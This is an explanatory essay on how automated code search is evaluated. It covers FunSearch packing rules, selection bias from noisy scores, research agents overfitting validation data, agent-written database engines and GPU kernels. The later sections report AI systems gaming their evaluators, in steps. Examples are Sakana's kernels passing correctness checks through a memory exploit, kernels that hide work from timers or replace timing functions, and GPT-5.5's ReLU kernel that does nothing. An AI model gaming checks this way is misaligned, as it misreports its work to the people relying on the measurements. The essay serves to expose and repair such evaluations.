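1. If any bins would have a gap of at most $a$, put the item into the fullest of them.
2. Otherwise, consider only bins that would have a gap of at least $b$, and choose among them with a standard rule such as first fit or worst fit.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

With $a=0$ and $b=2$, this is also the perfect rule for items of size 2 and 3 in bins that hold 6.

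Herrmann and Pallez tried many pairs of thresholds on each distribution. For item sizes from 20 to 100, the best pair was $a=5$ and $b=24$, with first fit in the second step. An item of size 60 then goes into a bin with 60 to 65 free or at least 84 free, but not into one with 66 to 83 free. Setting $b$ slightly above the smallest item size makes sense because only about one item in twenty would fit into a gap of 23. This rule beat c12 by 0.71% and best fit by 2.71% on average. On the Weibull lists, $a=1$ and $b=21$ with worst fit beat c14 by 0.12%, EoH by 0.15% and best fit by 3.39%.

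All of these experiments, including the tuning, take a few minutes on a laptop. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 and 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours for one FunSearch experiment.

When Herrmann and Pallez retuned the simple rule's thresholds for each of the other uniform and Weibull distributions they tried, it also beat best fit and the evolved rules. This comparison favours their rule, because they did not retune the evolved ones. They acknowledge that with fixed thresholds their rule would be just as specialised as c12. Its advantage is that it has only two numbers to adjust, and both have a clear meaning.

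The rule suits long lists with few small items. If all items are smaller than $b$, the rule can use up to $c/(c-b)$ times as many bins as the best packing, where $c$ is the bin capacity. With $c=150$ and $b=24$, that is up to 19% more bins.

### Readable and interpretable code

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable" and are easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. Herrmann and Pallez set a higher standard. They call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They conclude that someone who read the code of c14 or EoH could not have predicted that it would beat best fit, although the code of both is short and readable. They found c14's threshold of about 21, a number that appears nowhere in the code, by watching what the program did, as they would have done with a program whose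 code they couldn't see.

This criticism applies less to c12, whose code contains both its thresholds, 7 and 21. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had also described the general strategy in 2023. They observed that several of their rules use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight and otherwise tend to leave a larger space, which avoids small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. Herrmann and Pallez made this description precise and showed that it roughly fits c14 too.

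EoH's rule is also easier to analyse than Herrmann and Pallez suggest. If $g$ is the gap, then apart from a constant, the score is

$$\frac{s+g}{(e^g+0.7)\,e^g}+\frac{s\sqrt g}{s+g}.$$

The constant is larger when the gap is more than three times the item's size. The first term is large for very small gaps and close to zero for the rest. For an item of size 40, a gap of 0 scores 23.5, a gap of 1 scores 5.4 and a gap of 2 scores 2.0. A new bin leaves a gap of 60 and scores 3.1. The second term first exceeds 3.1 when the gap reaches 27. The rule therefore accepts gaps of 0 or 1, rejects gaps from 2 to 26 and accepts larger ones, which is the two-threshold pattern again. The lower threshold is the same as in the tuned rule for Weibull lists.

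A reader can therefore work out what EoH's rule does from the code alone. Predicting that it would beat best fit is harder, because its performance also depends on the sizes of the arriving items and the length of the list.

### Whether the problem was open

Herrmann and Pallez also question whether FunSearch solved a problem that anyone had worked on. Most theoretical studies of online packing assume that the distribution of item sizes is unknown. Almost all the studies they found that assume a known distribution looked at sizes spread evenly from zero upwards. They found no earlier work on evenly spread sizes with a minimum above zero, or on sizes that follow a Weibull distribution. They think the most plausible explanation is that nobody thought these cases important, but they also consider that someone had solved them and thought the solution too simple to publish, or that they had missed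 the relevant papers.

For the evenly spread sizes, however, they had missed relevant papers. In *CHAMP*, Asta, Özcan and Parkes (2016) studied this same case, with bins that hold 150 and sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100. Their rule is a table with a score for every combination of free space and item size, and a genetic algorithm adjusts the scores by packing 100,000 items at a time. The rule filled the bins to 97.88% on average, against 95.82% for best fit, so it used about 2.1% fewer bins. This is close to the 2.0% that Herrmann and Pallez measured for c12, though on much longer lists.

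Asta and colleagues had also found the main idea behind the two thresholds. In a table for a smaller problem, they saw that the algorithm had ruled out most, but not all, of the choices that leave an unfillable gap. Ruling out the rest made the results much worse. A good rule therefore has to allow some small losses, as the threshold $a$ does. Asta and colleagues thought a simple formula was unlikely to capture such tables, but didn't exclude the possibility. Herrmann and Pallez's rule shows that a simple formula can at least do well on this distribution.

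Neither Romera-Paredes and colleagues, in the FunSearch paper, nor Herrmann and Pallez cite *CHAMP* or Özcan and Parkes's paper. Romera-Paredes and colleagues do mention other packing rules made by genetic programming, including some that beat best fit by storing information about earlier items. They make a more modest claim for bin packing than their critics imply. In their abstract, "established open problems" refers to the cap sets. For bin packing, they claim new heuristics that improve on "widely used baselines".

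### Which of the four claims hold

Nobody needed the test lists packed, so these results don't include a better solution to a particular problem. Anyone with a complete list to pack could use an offline method, which can look at all the items before placing any.

The evidence does show that c12 and c14 are better specialists than best fit, since they beat it on held-out lists in the original study and on new lists in both later ones. Their usefulness depends on how well the user knows the distribution and how stable it is. Asta and colleagues argued in 2016 that specialised rules are useful in practice, because people tend to have problems with particular characteristics and could automatically re-tune a rule when these change. *Beyond Average Performance* (2026) applies this idea to mixed problems by grouping similar instances and evolving specialised rules for each group. Sim and colleagues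 object to the cost of evolving rules that work only on a narrow range of instances. But a company that packs jobs onto thousands of machines could soon recover the $1,400 cost if it needed 2% fewer machines.

Best fit is a weak baseline for a heuristic tuned to one distribution, though, because it does not use the distribution. *Online Bin Packing with Predictions* (2021) describes a hand-designed method that uses a forecast of how often each item size will occur. The method finds the best packing for a representative batch and reserves a place for each expected item. Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite this work but compare FunSearch only with first fit and best fit. Since a table of scores and a rule with two thresholds achieved similar gains, most of c12's advantage probably came from tuning to a known distribution, and little from the language model.

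Only c12 came close to generalising well, and best fit still beat it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had claimed only that their rule generalised to longer lists, and the later tests support this.

The idea of avoiding awkward gaps can be reused, but *CHAMP* used it seven years before FunSearch. Few people seem to have learned it from the evolved programs either. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper and 91 of them mentioned bin packing, but Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the evolved rules themselves.

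Their own rule does build on them. They concede that knowing best fit could be beaten may have helped them find it, but they call this "informed exploration" rather than an insight from the language model. That seems too strict for c12, because their rule keeps c12's structure and changes the thresholds from 7 and 22 to 5 and 24. FunSearch gave them a useful lead, as it did the mathematicians who worked on admissible sets. *CHAMP* could have given them a similar lead if they had known about it.

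## Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

The lists on which FunSearch scored its Weibull packing rules were long enough that luck with the item sizes mostly averaged out. Many evaluators are much noisier. A program that calls a language model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, and a trained neural network's score depends partly on the random numbers it started from. When scores are noisy, a system that keeps the highest-scoring of many programs tends to keep a lucky one. Selection bias is the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true performance.

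### The size of the bias

Suppose that a system tests $n$ equally good programs with true score $\mu$. Program $i$ gets the measured score $\mu + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The system keeps the highest score, so the winner's expected excess is $\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i]$. For any positive number $t$,

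$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t\max_i \varepsilon_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t\varepsilon_i}\big] \;=\; n\,e^{\,t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The left inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the right one because the largest of $n$ positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i] \;\le\; \frac{\ln n}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

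The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln n}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. If the noise is independent from program to program, the true excess approaches this bound as $n$ grows, though slowly. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the figures are:

| Candidates | Winner's expected excess | $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points | 5.6 points |
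| 1,000 | 6.5 points | 7.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 points | 10.5 points |

If someone tries 1,000 variants of a program and the best one beats the original by 5 points, that gain is smaller than luck alone would produce.

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, and going from 50 to 1,000 adds only 2 points. But the bias is proportional to $\sigma$, and halving $\sigma$ takes four times as many test questions. A small test set is therefore usually a bigger problem than a long search.

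Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the choice worthwhile but doesn't remove the bias. If their true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\tau$, then on average only a fraction

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. With $\sigma = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, the best of 50 seems to be 5 points above average and is really about 1 point above.

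Luck that all candidates share has no effect on the choice. If every program faces the same unusually hard questions, all the scores fall together and the ranking stays the same. The $\sigma$ in the formula covers only the luck that differs from one candidate to another.

One evaluation on fresh instances is enough to score the winner without selection bias, but it can't recover a better program that the system discarded earlier because of an unlucky score.

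### The scaffold experiment

Gideoni and colleagues studied this problem in the automatic design of agent scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that answers a question by calling a language model several times, for example once to draft a solution and again to check it. The questions came from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each scaffold could call GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, up to ten times per question.

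During the search, each scaffold answered the 2024 questions three times, for a total of 90 answers. The search compared candidates by their accuracy on these answers, called the validation score. The winning scaffold was then tested on the 2025 questions. Validation sets in this field are small because evaluating one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, depending on the model.

Gideoni and colleagues compared two code-evolution systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with a simple baseline that generates 50 separate scaffolds with a language model and keeps the best. They also tested majority voting, a hand-designed method that runs the model on the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

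Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between validation and test for all three automated searches, compared with about 5 for majority voting. Every scaffold found by a search did worse than majority voting on the test.

Gideoni and colleagues think the 2025 exam was probably harder, which would explain a drop for every method. The model's training data also ran to June 2024, so it may have included the 2024 questions. The majority vote dropped by 5 points. Nobody had picked it from dozens of candidates for its high score, so its drop is a rough measure of the difference between the exams.

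Selection bias could account for most of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a typical scaffold would need more than 20 times as many evaluations as usual to reduce the standard deviation of its accuracy to 0.5 points. The usual standard deviation is therefore about $0.5 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 2.2$ points, so the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it is.

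They also evaluated the winning scaffolds ten times instead of three. The validation scores of all the automatically designed scaffolds fell, although the questions were the same as before. A scaffold that had merely adapted to the 2024 questions would have kept its high score on them, so at least part of the original score was luck. The baseline's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve also disappeared. The estimated probability that a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat a run of the baseline's was 0.49. (A later section discusses what else the study found about search methods.)

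### Evaluating the leaders again

Evaluating every scaffold 60 times would be too expensive, so Gideoni and colleagues recommend an *evaluation cascade*, which gives every candidate a brief test and then re-evaluates only the most promising ones more thoroughly. They estimate that re-evaluating the top 20% costs half as much as giving every candidate the thorough test. For example, if 50 scaffolds take the exam three times each and the best ten then take it ten more times each, the total is 250 exams. Giving all 50 the exam ten times would take 500.

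The second round should use new runs, because averaging in the first scores would keep some of their luck. The system still picks the best of ten, and with ten repetitions the standard deviation is about 1.2 points, so the final winner's score may still be almost 2 points too high. The published score should come from a further test, for which Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 answers and a 95% confidence interval.

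Their other remedy is to compare the finalists differently, because an average can hide large differences between runs. In their example, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine comparisons in ten.

The *probability of dominance* is the probability that one run of a scaffold beats one run of every alternative:

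$$P(A_1 > A_2, \dots, A_M).$$

To estimate the probability that scaffold $A_1$ comes first, one goes through the ways of drawing one recorded score from each of the $M$ scaffolds and counts how often $A_1$ wins, splitting the credit in a tie. If a steady scaffold competes with nine erratic ones that each have a bad run 90% of the time, it wins when all nine have a bad run, with probability $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$. Each erratic scaffold wins with a probability of about 7%, so this method picks the steady one.

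This criterion protects against being misled by a single spectacular run, but it isn't always what a user wants. Someone who will run the scaffold thousands of times and cares about the total number of correct answers should compare averages, and so should choose the erratic scaffold if its 100% runs are real. If the average is in doubt, more runs are needed to estimate it.

With both remedies, the simple baseline found a scaffold that beat every scaffold found without them. The search had therefore stopped picking bad scaffolds, but its best one performed only about as well as a majority vote of ten, which is a much simpler method.

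### Research agents that submit the wrong solution

The same difficulty affects agents that do machine-learning research. Many studies test them on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the website Kaggle to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent gets the training data, writes and runs programs for, say, 24 hours, and submits one solution. It earns a medal if its score on hidden test data would have earned one in the original competition. During the search it has only validation scores, which it usually calculates on part of the training data.

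Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tracked an agent called AIDE over 24 hours. Its medal rate as judged by validation scores kept rising, while its real medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly. They then gave several agents access to test scores, which agents normally lack. Using test scores throughout the search raised the medal rate by 9.4 to 16.6 points, depending on the agent. Using them only for the final choice, with validation scores guiding the search as usual, raised it by 9 to 13 points.

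So the agents had often produced a better solution than the one they submitted. A perfect final choice closed the whole gap for the two agents with more elaborate search strategies, and more than 60% of it for the two that always worked on the current leader. By comparison, all of Toledo and colleagues' improvements to the search raised the best medal rate by 8.1 points, from 39.6% to 47.7%.

The figure of 9 to 13 points probably overestimates what better selection could achieve. Test scores are noisy too, so the highest of many test scores is partly due to luck. Luck probably also inflates the reported gain of about 10% when agents could submit their top three solutions by validation score and count the best result.

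Toledo and colleagues called the problem overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), a group that included many of the same researchers, later suspected instead that the validation scores were inconsistent. Each program chose how to split the data and reported its own score, so a program could win because its split happened to be easy. Some programs had bugs that produced a perfect validation score on any data.

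Their new agent uses a fixed division. It trains on 80% of the labelled data. A separate program scores each solution on another 10%, whose labels the agent never sees, and the system uses the last 10% only to choose the final submission. The results show the agent's average position on the human leaderboards, where 100 means first place:

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
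| The agent's own splits and scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden splits | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested whether the agent was also fitting its solutions to the 10% that guided the search. They made the final choice using either that 10% or the 10% that the search had never used. The first method worked almost as well as the second, and performance on the real test kept rising with both. They concluded that noise, not memorisation of the data, had caused the earlier decline.

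This fits the formula above, because when all solutions are scored on the same data, most of their luck is shared and no longer affects which one is chosen. But the protocol fixed the split, hid the labels and took the scoring away from the agent all at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. There were also few candidates by the standards of code evolution. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, an agent that runs one experiment at a time gets through only about 1 to 20 solutions a day on the heavier tasks. They don't rule out real overfitting once agents have more computing power.

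### How feedback uses up a held-out set

The calculations so far assumed that candidates didn't depend on earlier scores. In code evolution they do, which can make the bias much larger. As Google explained in a 2015 post about machine-learning competitions, when a team changes its model after seeing a score on held-out data, the model comes to depend on that data. The usual statistical guarantee then no longer applies, and the score may keep improving while true performance doesn't.

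As an extreme example, suppose somebody submits 1,000 sheets of random answers to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each sheet scores 50%, give or take half a point. The best of the 1,000 scores about 51.6%, which is ordinary selection bias. But the guesser can also use the other scores, by reversing every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%. All 1,000 sheets are then slightly better than chance on these questions, and a majority vote among them on each question scores about 60%, though it would still score 50% on new questions.

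With $k$ sheets and $n$ questions, the expected score of the vote is about

$$\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The excess therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions, until it becomes large, instead of the square root of its logarithm. No honest researcher would do this on purpose. But a search that keeps high-scoring programs and combines parts of them may accumulate luck in a similar way, if less efficiently.

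The simplest protection is to use a held-out set once and then replace it, but good test data can be expensive. Two mechanisms allow a held-out set to be reused more times by limiting what each evaluation result reveals about it.

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a method in which analysts can reach the held-out data only through a differentially private algorithm. Such an algorithm gives any particular answer with nearly the same probability if a single data point changes. Its answers therefore reveal very little about individual data points, so an analyst can't easily fit a model to them. In the best-known version, the algorithm scores a model on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two scores roughly agree, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knew. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and only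 these answers reduce the number of times the held-out set can be reliably reused.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a stricter method, designed for competition leaderboards. It stores the best score so far. When a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the competitor sees only the old best score. With a step of 2 points, the guesser in the example would need a sheet that scores above 52%, which is four standard deviations above chance and happens about once in 30,000 tries. After 1,000 sheets the guesser would most likely have learned nothing. Blum and Hardt also devised a version that sets the step automatically.

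The guarantee limits the leaderboard error, which is the largest gap during the competition between the displayed best score and the true performance of the best model submitted so far. For the original Ladder, the bound shrinks roughly as $1/n^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved this to $1/n^{0.4}$ with a randomised version. Ignoring constants, the two bounds are 4.6 and 2.5 percentage points for 10,000 examples, compared with 1 point for a single model on an untouched test set. Both bounds hold against any strategy, so ordinary competitors should cause smaller errors.

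The Ladder would be a poor evaluator for code evolution itself, because it does not report the small gains that such a search builds on. It is better suited to a second test set that the system uses occasionally to check whether its gains are real.

### Why human competitions overfitted so little

On this theory, machine-learning benchmarks should have stopped working long ago. Researchers put their test sets on the internet and reused them for years. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and each may have involved many unreported evaluations.

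Two studies of machine-learning benchmarks found surprisingly little overfitting from repeated testing. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Competitors had repeatedly checked their progress on a public leaderboard, and a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The study compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Benjamin Recht and colleagues had collected new test images for ImageNet, the central image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s. Models were less accurate on the new images but kept almost the same order. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most accuracy and dropped in the ranking.

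Moritz Hardt, the co-inventor of the Ladder, has studied why this worked. In the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and an essay with the same title, Hardt accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks, including that they encourage gaming and misrepresent what models can do. But he argues that benchmarks were mainly useful for ranking models, and that the rankings carried over well to other data even though the accuracy figures didn't. The main ImageNet models kept the same order even when trained from scratch on ImageNot, a noisy dataset that researchers built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

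Hardt is less confident about language models. Nobody outside the companies that build them knows what data they were trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because its training data resembled the test. He suggests training all models on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Many benchmarks now also combine scores from a range of tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can change the order of the top models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarizes his view that AI benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

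### Agents that submit thousands of times

The good human record is partly due to the size of the test sets. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the measured accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would look only about 0.6 points too good. In the scaffold experiment, with 30 questions, the best of 50 would look 5 points too good. An automated search could therefore be quite safe from ordinary selection bias if its test set is as large as ImageNet's, while even a person who tries only 50 ideas is not safe with 30 questions.

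The other part is how people used the feedback. Kaggle limits how often a team can submit, and researchers usually have some reason for a change besides the last score. An agent can submit continuously, and a code-evolution system uses the scores of earlier programs to produce every new one.

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives agents 24 hours and unlimited submissions on each of 29 machine-learning tasks. The agents receive a validation score after every submission but never see the hidden test score. On average, the hidden scores kept improving throughout the 24 hours, so the agents weren't merely fitting the validation data. The exceptions included Claude Fable 5.1's work on speeding up a language model, where the hidden score sometimes fell as the validation score reached a new high. Models that submitted more often did slightly worse on the hidden tests,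 but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and based on only a few models.

These agents, however, made only dozens of submissions per task, not thousands. GPT-5.6 Sol only adjusted the settings of an existing method in more than half of its sampled rounds, while Fable 5.1 did so in 7%. Either kind of agent could overfit a validation set if it ran long enough, but one that mostly adjusts settings relies more directly on small score differences, which are the most likely to be due to luck.

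The Kaggle results and the experiments with research agents therefore don't show what happens after 10,000 rounds of feedback from the same data. In the example with the random answer sheets, 10,000 submissions on 10,000 questions would be enough to score 79% without any knowledge of the subject. A real search is unlikely to exploit its feedback so efficiently. But FunSearch evaluated about a million programs on its five Weibull training lists. A system that uses its data this intensively needs to be tested on data the search has never used.

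## Algorithms that exploit the test data or the measurement

Testing on fresh data corrects for luck, but it doesn't help if the new data have the same quirks as the old or if the evaluator is faulty. A program that fits a quirk of the test data still does its task, but it performs well only on data with that quirk, so more varied data can expose it. A program that exploits the measurement gets a high score without doing the task at all, for example by returning an answer that the evaluator left in memory. Fixing this usually requires repairing the evaluator.

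### Database engines written by agents

A database engine is the program that answers queries about stored tables. Most engines are general-purpose, because their makers can't know the tables or the queries in advance. In *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026), AI agents instead wrote engines for particular queries on particular data. The agents chose how to store the tables, wrote the code for each query and proved the code correct. The whole process cost about $2,310.

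Lao and Trummer compared the new engines with two established general-purpose engines, DuckDB and Umbra. They used TPC-H, an old suite of 22 business queries on artificial data, and SEC-EDGAR, a newer set of six queries on company filings. By geometric mean, the new engines were 22 times faster than Umbra on TPC-H and 61 times faster than DuckDB on SEC-EDGAR, and the other two speedups fell between these. By total time for the 22 TPC-H queries, they were 12 to 16 times faster than Umbra. This speedup is smaller because the total depends mostly on the slow queries, while the geometric mean gives every query the same weight.

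Thomas Neumann, the researcher behind Umbra, responded in *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), a post on the blog Database Architects. Neumann began with a calculation. On a version of TPC-H ten times smaller, the queries read roughly 15 GB of compressed data, and the memory of Neumann's computer delivers 54 GB per second. Moving the data therefore takes at least

$$\frac{15\ \text{GB}}{54\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.28\ \text{s}.$$

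Umbra answers all 22 queries in about 0.54 seconds on that computer, so an engine that reads the same data could be at most 1.9 times faster. Better compression might help a little, but not tenfold. Lao and Trummer used a different machine, so the exact limit would differ, but a 22-fold speedup strongly suggested that their engines weren't reading most of the data.

Neumann found that the agents had moved much of the work to when the engine loads the tables. For example, query 2 returns the 100 suppliers with the highest account balances that meet certain conditions. The agents had the engine store a list of suppliers sorted by balance, so it can go down the list and stop soon after finding 100. The query takes 0.73 milliseconds, compared with 165 for a version without structures like this list.

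Lao and Trummer forbade stored answers, precomputed totals and extra copies of the data, and their audit found no violations. But they allowed indexes, which are sorted lists that show where to find rows, and an index designed for one known query can remove most of the work of running it. They ran DuckDB and Umbra with the default storage designs, although a person who knew the queries could have added indexes to those engines too. Part of the lead may therefore come from unequal tuning.

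### The precedent of TPC-D

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), the industry body behind TPC-H, had faced this problem before with TPC-D, a benchmark it approved in 1995 to represent users who ask a database unpredictable questions. Four years later, the council's administrator reported that times on several queries had "plunged nearly to zero" (Shanley, 1999, *TPC Benchmark Status*). Database companies had introduced structures that compute and store totals when the data are loaded.

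Council members agreed that this was useful to customers who run the same reports repeatedly, but TPC-D no longer measured how well an engine handled unexpected queries. In 1999, the TPC replaced it with two benchmarks (TPC, 1999). TPC-R was for queries known in advance, and TPC-H restricted indexes and precomputed totals to keep its queries closer to unexpected ones. The speed claimed for GenDB-V's fastest engines is the kind that TPC-R was designed to test. Their times on TPC-H are little evidence of how quickly they could answer a new query.

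### A formula for row numbers

In another experiment, the agents had to leave the tables as plain columns in their original order, without indexes. The engines were then 1.84 to 5.49 times faster than DuckDB and Umbra. Neumann thought a speedup of about three times was plausible, but the code for query 18 contained another shortcut.

This query has to match orders with other records, and an engine normally builds a lookup table to find the matches. TPC-H's data come from a program called dbgen, which numbers orders in a regular way. It uses only the first eight numbers in each block of 32. The agents' code calculates where order number $k$ should be:

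$$\text{row} = 8\left\lfloor \frac{k}{32} \right\rfloor + (k \bmod 32) - 1,$$

counting rows from zero. Order 70, for instance, should be in row $8\times 2 + 6 - 1 = 21$. The code looks there, and if it finds order 70, it has made the match at almost no cost. If not, it searches in a much slower way. It finds customers even more simply, by looking for customer $k$ in row $k-1$.

The guess is always right on dbgen's data. But deleting an early row moves all later rows up by one, so the guesses for them fail. Neumann warned that a single deletion or insertion could force the engine onto the slow path.

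Lao and Trummer checked for overfitting by running queries with new parameter values. GenDB-V's engines stayed fast, which Lao and Trummer took as evidence that the code generalises beyond the values used in development. But the queries still ran on the same database, so this check couldn't reveal a shortcut that depends on the order of the rows.

The SEC-EDGAR results give some idea of how the agents' engines perform on data that dbgen didn't generate. With plain columns and one processor thread, the engines were 3.4 times faster than Umbra in total time on TPC-H but only 1.6 times faster on SEC-EDGAR. With 32 threads, they were slightly slower than Umbra on SEC-EDGAR. These results can't show how much of the difference was due to dbgen, because SEC-EDGAR has only six queries and a much smaller database.

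### What the proof covers

GenDB-V's engines come with formal proofs, which a separate program checks. Slightly simplified, the theorem for a query is

$$\text{for every valid database } D \text{ and parameter } p:\quad E(D,p) \in \text{Allowed}(D,p).$$

Here $E(D,p)$ is the engine's answer, and $\text{Allowed}(D,p)$ is the set of answers that the query language SQL permits. The engine may also report that a number is too large to handle. A database is valid if it satisfies the declared rules for its tables, such as which columns may be empty.

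The theorem doesn't cover speed. The code for query 18 checks each guess and searches properly when the guess is wrong, so it is correct on every valid database but fast only on those whose rows are numbered like dbgen's. The checker also confirms that the program eventually finishes, but a very slow search meets that condition. Excluding the shortcut would require proving a limit on running time for every database, or measuring speed on databases with different row orders.

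The proofs were still valuable because they meant an unjustified assumption could only make GenDB-V's engine slow, not produce wrong answers. Such assumptions did produce wrong answers in Bespoke OLAP, a similar system that relies on tests. Lao and Trummer found wrong answers on valid databases for 16 of its 28 queries. One of its programs failed when an order had more than 64 lines. Another left out one of 22 rows on the original SEC-EDGAR data when asked about a currency that hadn't been used in development.

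### Lao's reply

In the comments on Database Architects, Jiale Lao agreed that Neumann's observations were correct. Lao explained that GenDB-V builds an engine for one customer's data, frequent queries and hardware. Lao said other queries should go to a general-purpose engine such as Umbra or DuckDB, which could also replace the slow fallback. Lao's claim is that GenDB-V's engines are better at the specific work they are built for, and the evidence supported a similar claim for FunSearch's packing rules.

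Lao also said that an engine may fairly rely on a property that its own storage creates, or one that the customer declares and the system checks, but not on "an accident of the generator", and promised to restrict the agents accordingly. This distinction is sensible, because the engine can recreate a sorted list whenever it loads new data, and a customer can say whether order numbers will stay regular. No customer has made such a promise about dbgen's numbering. An index for a single query is also useful only if the customer keeps running that query.

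Lao gave the agents' method for query 21, which looks for suppliers responsible for late orders, as an example of a good idea. DuckDB and Umbra answer the query with two joins that compare lines of the same order. The agents' storage keeps the lines of each order together, so the engine can compare them directly. The method doesn't compute any part of the answer in advance, and Lao pointed out that any engine could use the idea.

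The idea seems sound, but its published speedup comes from the plain-column experiment. The engine was 5.1 times faster than Umbra in that experiment because the original file already kept the lines of each order together, and it had a slower method in case they weren't. Lao's comment describes a version that groups the lines itself. The same method can therefore be fair in one version and depend on the test data in another, although real order records may often arrive grouped too.

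Neumann replied that the paper's title, a call to stop handcrafting engines, presents GenDB-V as a replacement for engines it still needs as a fallback. According to *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent, Lao later agreed to change the title and test finished engines on new workloads.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Neural networks spend most of their time in such kernels, so faster ones save a lot of money. They are also popular targets for code evolution because an evaluator can easily run and time them.

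In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used a language model and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. Outside analysts tried to verify the speedups but couldn't. Sakana then admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and that some kernels had avoided the correctness check.

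*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes how an exploit of this kind can work:

1. The evaluator runs the original PyTorch operation to get the correct answer, then releases the memory that held it.
2. The new kernel asks for memory for its own answer and happens to receive the same memory, with the correct answer still in it.
3. The kernel leaves some or all of the memory unchanged.
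4. The evaluator compares the two answers and finds that they match.

A kernel that calculates nothing could pass this check in almost no time if it received the memory that still held the correct answer. Keeping that memory reserved until the comparison is over prevents this.

Sakana published a revised method and a stricter benchmark in September 2025, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). The paper includes kernels with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times that passed the checks of KernelBench, the most widely used benchmark in this field. Later users of Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels had to screen it themselves. For example, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) starts with the fastest kernel marked as correct for each of 59 problems and rejects kernels that cheat or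 simply call PyTorch until it finds an acceptable one.

Cheating can be simple. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes programs that call the original PyTorch operation and then use a custom kernel to copy the result. Others add zero to a number or multiply it by one so that they appear to use a new kernel.

### How often generated kernels fail stricter checks

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran agents at the chip company NVIDIA on 235 kernel problems. They flagged 14.5% of the submissions for exploiting the evaluator. Some kernels did their work where the timer couldn't record it. Others calculated the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned a stored copy during the timed runs. A few replaced the timing functions.

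Researchers at Meta and Stanford re-tested kernels from seven language models in *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). KernelBench fills its test inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1. One of its problems is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the size of the test input and returned the input unchanged. Because the test had no negative numbers, this output was always correct, and the kernel scored a 374-fold speedup.

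This kernel has both faults, since it relies on an accident of the test data to avoid doing the task. To catch such cases, Zhang and colleagues repeated each test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They also made the comparison fairer by switching on a faster mode of PyTorch that users can enable with one line of code. With both changes, the average speedup for GPT-5.5, which had the best results of the seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

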